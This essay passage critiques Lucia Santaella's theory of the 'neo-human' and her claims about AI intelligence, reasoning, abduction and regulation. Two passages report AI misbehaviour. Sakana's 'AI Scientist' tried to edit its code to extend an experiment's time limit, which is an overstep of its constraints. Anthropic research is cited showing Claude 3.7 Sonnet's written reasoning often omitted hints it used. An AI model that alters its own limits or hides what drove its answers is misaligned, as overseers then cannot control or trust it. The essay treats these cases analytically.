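Santaella cites toddlers in support of the neo-human, and they are indeed skilful with phones. In a survey of the parents of 82 Irish children aged one to three, published by Caroline Ahearne and colleagues in 2016, the median age for being able to swipe and unlock a touch screen was 24 months. It is less clear that this skill reflects a new kind of cognition. In 2009 Elizabeth Zack and colleagues showed 15-month-olds how to press a button, either on a toy or on a touch-screen image of it. The babies copied the action well on the version they had seen, but much less well when they had to switch from toy to screen or from screen to toy. They were a little younger than Santaella's toddlers and had only one action to learn, but the result is a reason not to infer a general change in the mind from skill with a screen.

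She told Barcelos that she had found a rich literature on the subject among AI specialists, who study how babies think in order to improve machines. But babies learned quickly long before there were phones, so this research doesn't show that today's toddlers think in a new way.

Her other piece of evidence is a claim in *Inteligência contínua*, made without naming a source, that there were already 6.58 connected devices per person in 2020. The figure is identical to a forecast that Dave Evans of Cisco, the network equipment maker, published in 2011. He expected 50 billion devices and 7.6 billion people by 2020, or 6.58 devices per person. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were 21.7 billion active connected devices at the end of 2020, or about 2.8 per person, less than half of Santaella's figure.

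The lower figure still fits her prediction that communication on Earth will come to look mainly nonhuman, because more and more of it passes between devices. But it has little bearing on cognition, because many of these devices are meters, cameras and factory sensors that nobody thinks with. An average also hides the gap between someone with a phone, a watch and a laptop and someone with none.

### Growth without progress

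Santaella insists that the growth of intelligence is not progress, because its contradictions grow with it. Following the French thinker Edgar Morin, she calls the human species *demens* (mad) as well as *sapiens*. She also agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that modern societies do not seem intelligent. Her examples include pollution, the destruction of species, the worship of consumption, the failure to remedy global injustice and the rise of a radical right. She concludes that collective intelligence can grow without becoming wiser.

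Nilsson's definition makes this conclusion awkward. A society that ruins its environment despite scientists' warnings is not functioning appropriately or with foresight, so by that definition it lacks intelligence as well as wisdom. A definition that Santaella takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2023 would suit her better. For Russell, an entity is intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, so its intelligence can grow while its objectives remain foolish.

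Chapter 12 deals with the social, psychological and environmental consequences. Its section headings include the dark sides of AI, ethics, the consequences of datafication, the defence of privacy, the Anthropocene and the "Capitalocene". Santaella's articles and interviews are the openly available sources for her reasoning on these subjects.

Santaella told Barcelos that people give their data to large technology companies for free, and that algorithms then monitor the "digital twins" users leave online and control much of their financial, working and legal lives, as well as their health and movements. In *Travessias da digitalização*, she adds that people can also use sensors to monitor one another, such as their children or employees. Such data extraction is a risk of the second step in her argument, because it is hard to take a memory out of someone's head, but once it is in an external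 medium, another person can copy it, sell it or withhold it.

In the same article, Santaella describes "filter bubbles", in which algorithms show users mostly what agrees with their beliefs. She says the 2016 victories of Donald Trump and Brexit made it evident that search engines and social media promote ideological segregation. Later evidence is less clear. During the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on polarization. The experiment lasted three months, so it cannot rule out slower effects.

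The environmental harms are larger. In 2000 the scientists Paul Crutzen and Eugene Stoermer proposed the name "Anthropocene" for a geological epoch shaped by human activity. Santaella says it may have begun in the late eighteenth century, with the steam engine, or in 1945, with the first nuclear explosions and a steep rise in consumption. She treats the epoch as established, but in 2024 geologists voted against formally recognising it. The damage she describes is real regardless of that vote, which concerned the geological timescale.

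Writers who prefer the term "Capitalocene" blame capitalism, rather than humanity as a whole, for this damage. Santaella calls the Capitalocene the "perverse face" of the Anthropocene in one of her headings. This is hard to reconcile with a history that treats the entire species as the main actor. If a particular economic system caused most of the harm, the benefits of external intelligence may be just as unevenly distributed. Santaella told Barcelos that healthy adaptation to the new technologies requires fair conditions of citizenship and an end to deep social divisions, and that Brazil is far from having either.

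## Readers' responses and Santaella's arguments about generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Published responses to *Neo-humano* are few and mostly friendly. No full review of the book appears to be available online, although Chiachiri (2022) reviewed Santaella's 2021 book, *Humanos hiper-híbridos* ("Hyper-hybrid humans"), in *Transcendendo fronteiras*. Other scholars have discussed the neo-human briefly, in a comment on one of her articles, a theological essay and a footnote.

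The most direct response comes from Messias, who teaches psychoanalytic semiotics at PUC-SP, Santaella's university. In an invited comment on her 2023 article, he also discusses the book and calls the neo-human a hypothesis very well founded in the long history of the species. He offers no new evidence for it, and his assessment is not neutral, since he is a colleague who was invited to comment.

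He does question whether humans were ever not anthropocentric. He thinks people were already recording the world from their own point of view in European cave panels 30,000 years ago, and still do so when they say that streams sing or that viruses are villains. He therefore sees no innocent nature to return to. He argues that language and technology gave humans the power to alter the planet, so they will have to use the same means to limit the damage. He considers the idea of the neo-human valuable if it makes people take responsibility for the nature they are changing.

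The caves are doubtful evidence. At Chauvet in southern France, people painted lions, mammoths and rhinoceroses more than 30,000 years ago, but hardly any humans. Although everyone sees the world from a human point of view, some people don't conclude that only humans matter. Santaella (2025), in *Os mil nomes do Antropoceno*, makes a similar distinction when she writes that worldviews outside the West grant agency to animals, plants and things. She now presents the neo-human as an early step towards the new definition of the human that the ecological crisis demands. But she also describes her next project as a study of all the Earth's realms "without hierarchies", in a growing complexity that culminates in humans and their technologies. That sequence still puts humans at the top, so Messias's question applies to her as well.

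Cunha, who finds little difference between "neo-human" and "posthuman", would redefine the human through relationships. He draws on the theologians Raimon Panikkar, who saw a person as a knot of relations with the cosmos and the divine, and Jürgen Moltmann, who held that nobody can be an "I" without a "you". Someone who accepts this view will ask what kind of humanity the use of any technology cultivates. His account doesn't require a seventh cognitive revolution, since people depended on one another long before AI. But he says less about how thinking with a phone differs from thinking with a book.

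Cunha also cites the Brazilian neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who directly challenges the idea that intelligence is growing. Nicolelis argues that the brain adapts to its surroundings, so people who live by digital logic lose cognitive and creative abilities, and he warns of "digital zombies". Cunha contrasts him with the psychologist Elliot Aronson, who thinks human abilities have expanded despite similar fears about earlier technologies.

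An experiment in Turkey gives each of them some support. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand high-school students practise mathematics, some with GPT-4. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, but when they sat an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The experiment was too short to confirm Nicolelis's claims about lasting changes in the brain, but it fits the example of the shopkeeper's calculator and shows that the effect on learning depends heavily on the tool's design.

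In other texts, "neo-human" loses some of the meaning Santaella gave it. Conte, Devechi and Maciel (2025), in *Inteligência artificial e construção da autoria*, write of the "posthuman or transhuman or neo-human" body as if the three were the same, although Santaella rejects the transhumanist hope of escaping death. *Humanidade 3.0*, an essay on hybrid humanity, attributes to her the idea of a seventh cognitive revolution in which mind and machine fuse, although she reserves consciousness for humans.

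### Is AI intelligent?

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Santaella often had to defend the word "intelligence" against people who denied that it could apply to machines. In *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana*, she bases her defence on learning. Through backpropagation, an artificial neural network compares its output with the desired one and adjusts the connections in each layer to reduce the error. Santaella considers learning central to intelligence, so she regards a system that learns, corrects its errors and reaches its targets as intelligent, though its intelligence is of a different kind from that of humans.

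According to Cunha, Nicolelis disagrees, saying that the technology is not intelligent because it did not arise by selection and needs millions of people to keep it running. But a system's origin does not establish what it can do, and people also depend on one another to stay alive. Santaella's test, by contrast, is too easy to pass, since even a spam filter learns from its errors. Learning alone therefore shows little about how close these systems come to human thought.

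She had also noticed that people accept the intelligence of animals and even plants more easily than that of machines. Santaella and Dora Kaufman, a colleague at PUC-SP, offer a psychological explanation in *Generative artificial intelligence as humans' fourth narcissistic wound* (2024). Freud wrote in 1917 that science had dealt three blows to human self-love, through Copernicus, Darwin and his own discovery of the unconscious. Santaella and Kaufman add ChatGPT as a fourth, because it can hold a conversation, which people had thought only they could do. They think this also explains why the image generators released earlier in 2022 caused less uproar, since those mainly affected artists and designers, while everybody uses language.

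There are simpler explanations than wounded pride. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and many people feared for their jobs. Santaella told Ormaneze that the threat was greatest for people who do creative work to order. Wounded pride is also hard to test as an explanation, because any denial that machines are intelligent can count as a symptom of it, even when the sceptic has good reasons. Freud invited the same objection when he used the three blows to explain why people resisted psychoanalysis.

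Santaella and Kaufman were themselves cautious about what AI could do. In 2023, Harari and two co-authors wrote that AI was seizing the "master key to civilization" by mastering language. Santaella and Kaufman objected that a chatbot lacks that kind of autonomy because it acts only when a user activates it. That objection is weaker now that AI agents can work for hours on a single instruction. The pair also reported that speakers at a debate series in Montreal had found four aspects of human cognition missing from ChatGPT, including reasoning, but before the end of the year Santaella was arguing that AI reasons.

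### The argument that AI reasons

In *Novos dilemas da IA*, Santaella responds to OpenAI's release in September 2024 of o1, a model that spends more time working through a problem before it answers.

1. Thinking is the flow of signs in action.
2. Reasoning is thinking under self-control.
3. In people, both come mixed with feelings, desires and memories. Logic sets these aside and describes only the structure of inference, which is much the same for all minds. A system without feelings can therefore reason.
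4. AI reasons by induction when it draws general patterns from data, and by deduction in the mathematics of its networks.
5. Abduction, the forming of a new explanatory hypothesis, remains a human privilege "for now".

In an 1878 essay that Santaella cites, Peirce used the example of a bag of beans to explain the three kinds of inference. At the time, he called abduction "hypothesis".

| Inference | What the reasoner knows | What the reasoner concludes |
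|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans come from it | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans come from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and so are these beans | These beans come from this bag |

Her case is strongest for induction. A language model trained on a large sample of text can predict text it has never processed. This is an inference from a sample to the whole, and she rightly warns that such an inference is safe only if the sample is typical.

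Her argument that AI performs deduction is weaker. She points out that neural networks run on equations, but so do weather simulations, and nobody thinks they perform deduction. A system's output is better evidence. By 2026, AI models were writing long mathematical proofs that proof-checking software accepted, which is deduction by any ordinary standard.

Santaella makes self-control the mark of reasoning, but her examples of reasoning in AI are classifying, selecting and correlating data, which do not show self-control. She also stresses that humans choose the architecture, the training and the target. OpenAI's o1, the model that prompted her essay, offered a better example. According to OpenAI, it had learned in training to recognise its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. This resembles what Peirce meant by self-control, which is criticising and correcting one's own inferences.

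But the steps a model writes down are not always the ones that produce its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written steps mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. This is a problem for anyone who holds that thinking consists of signs, because the visible signs left out part of what produced the answer. Santaella could reply that the numbers inside the network are also signs, but she would then have to explain why they are signs when the numbers inside a weather simulation are not.

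### Abduction and the mathematics of 2026

For Peirce, abduction begins with a surprising fact. The reasoner thinks of a hypothesis that would make the fact unsurprising if it were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Santaella describes abduction as a hybrid of instinct and reason. She told Ormaneze that it is a human potential and that every scientific discovery has depended on it.

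AI has since made discoveries in mathematics. Fortes and Cocco, in a 2026 essay in the same series as Santaella's, regard mathematics as the field where the acceleration of AI is hardest to deny, because results there have to survive proof and correction. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold together from those in which hardly any can. In his post "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

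Peirce called this kind of proof, in which a construction makes the conclusion follow from the premises, "theorematic" deduction. The construction is not abduction in his strict sense, because it does not explain a surprising fact. For example, a geometer may draw an extra line across a triangle, after which the theorem is easy to prove. The geometer has to guess which line to draw, and that guess is abductive in a looser sense. The finished proof does not show how the AI arrived at its own guess. Even so, the result conflicts with Santaella's division of labour, in which machines deduce and humans discover, because this deduction required a discovery.

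An example from biology comes closer to the strict sense. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London were puzzled to find the same virus-like pieces of DNA in many species of bacteria, since the viruses that spread such DNA usually infect only a few. Early in 2025 they asked Google's "AI co-scientist" to explain this. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the pieces borrow tails from different viruses, which would let them enter different bacteria. The team had already found this in the laboratory but had not published it. One of their earlier papers contained part of the idea, so the system had a useful clue, as human scientists often do. The hypothesis still has the form that Peirce described, and it came only a few months after Santaella's "for now".

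Santaella could answer that real abduction needs instinct, and Peirce did believe that evolution had given people a knack for guessing right. But if abduction must involve a living body, no result could count against her claim. She would then be protecting a human privilege by definition, which is what she accuses people who deny machine intelligence of doing.

### A system that extended its own deadline

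The same essay also discusses "The AI Scientist", a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers from Oxford and the University of British Columbia to automate research, from the first idea to the finished paper. During tests, the system's experiments reached a time limit. Instead of making its code run faster, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

The edited code reminded Santaella of "Blade Runner", in which androids turn on their maker because he gave them short lives. She writes that wanting to endure is a mark of intelligence and above all of life, and she interprets the edit as something like a wish to go on existing.

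Her analogy is misleading because the limit applied to an experiment, not to the system's existence, so trying to extend it was not an attempt to survive. The analogy is also hard to reconcile with her view that machines feel nothing. Stuart Russell, whose definition of intelligence she borrows elsewhere, explains how a machine could have a reason to stay on without having feelings. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off. Santaella also quotes a practical warning from the journalist Benj Edwards, which holds without the analogy. An AI system does not have to be self-aware to do damage if people let it write and run code without supervision.

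### Regulation, a pause and "situated" ethics

Santaella wants humans to keep control of AI but opposes halting research. When Ormaneze asked her about scientists who had called for a halt, she replied that developers who had grown rich in Silicon Valley were acting out of unconscious guilt or putting on a show. She said their appeals could serve as warnings but offered no solutions. She quoted Peirce's maxim "Do not block the way of inquiry" and recommended regulating AI, as is done with biotechnology and genetic engineering. Her main example was the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers had debated for at least three years.

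The best-known appeal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Santaella's suspicion may fit Elon Musk, who signed the letter and founded an AI company the same year, but not Russell or Yoshua Bengio, who signed as university researchers. The signatories wanted the pause to give regulation time to catch up. They asked laboratories to use it to agree on safety rules, and developers to work with governments on regulation.

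They can also cite Peirce in their support. He stated his maxim in an 1898 lecture to warn against dogmas that close a question, such as the claim that something can never be known. Researchers could still study existing models during a pause in training larger ones. Peirce also thought that inquiry reaches the truth only in the long run, through a community that keeps investigating. If advanced AI might destroy that community, as some signatories feared, then slowing its development protects inquiry.

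Even genetic engineering, Santaella's own example, supports them, because the regulation she admires began with a pause. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules in February 1975.

Berg was addressing a small community with little money at stake, whereas AI companies compete fiercely, and none of the leading ones stopped in 2023. A better objection for Santaella would be that companies will not keep to a voluntary pause. But that objection supports making a pause legally binding, which would itself be a form of regulation.

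Beyond legislation, she asks for a "situated" ethics. It would still be based on universal human values, but people would also work out what AI does in each field and in countries with unequal power, and engineers would study ethics in their training. Santaella (2025), in *Inteligência artificial*, explains that the benefits and side effects of AI differ between education, health, law and banking. Her own example is art. Image generators tend towards the average of the pictures in their training data, so artists have to push them away from stereotypes. When Giselle Beiguelman made images of forgotten women from the past for an exhibition, she had to struggle against the system's age bias. A bank that uses AI to assess loans has other problems, such as explaining a refusal to a customer.

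This approach suits particular uses of AI better than it suits general-purpose models. The same model may tutor a child, draft a contract and write software, so a fault in it can affect all three fields at once. Santaella also asks people to speak only about the fields they know, and names education, creativity and ethics as hers. By that rule, developers, including those whose calls for a halt she attributed to guilt, are among the people best placed to speak about the dangers of the models they build.
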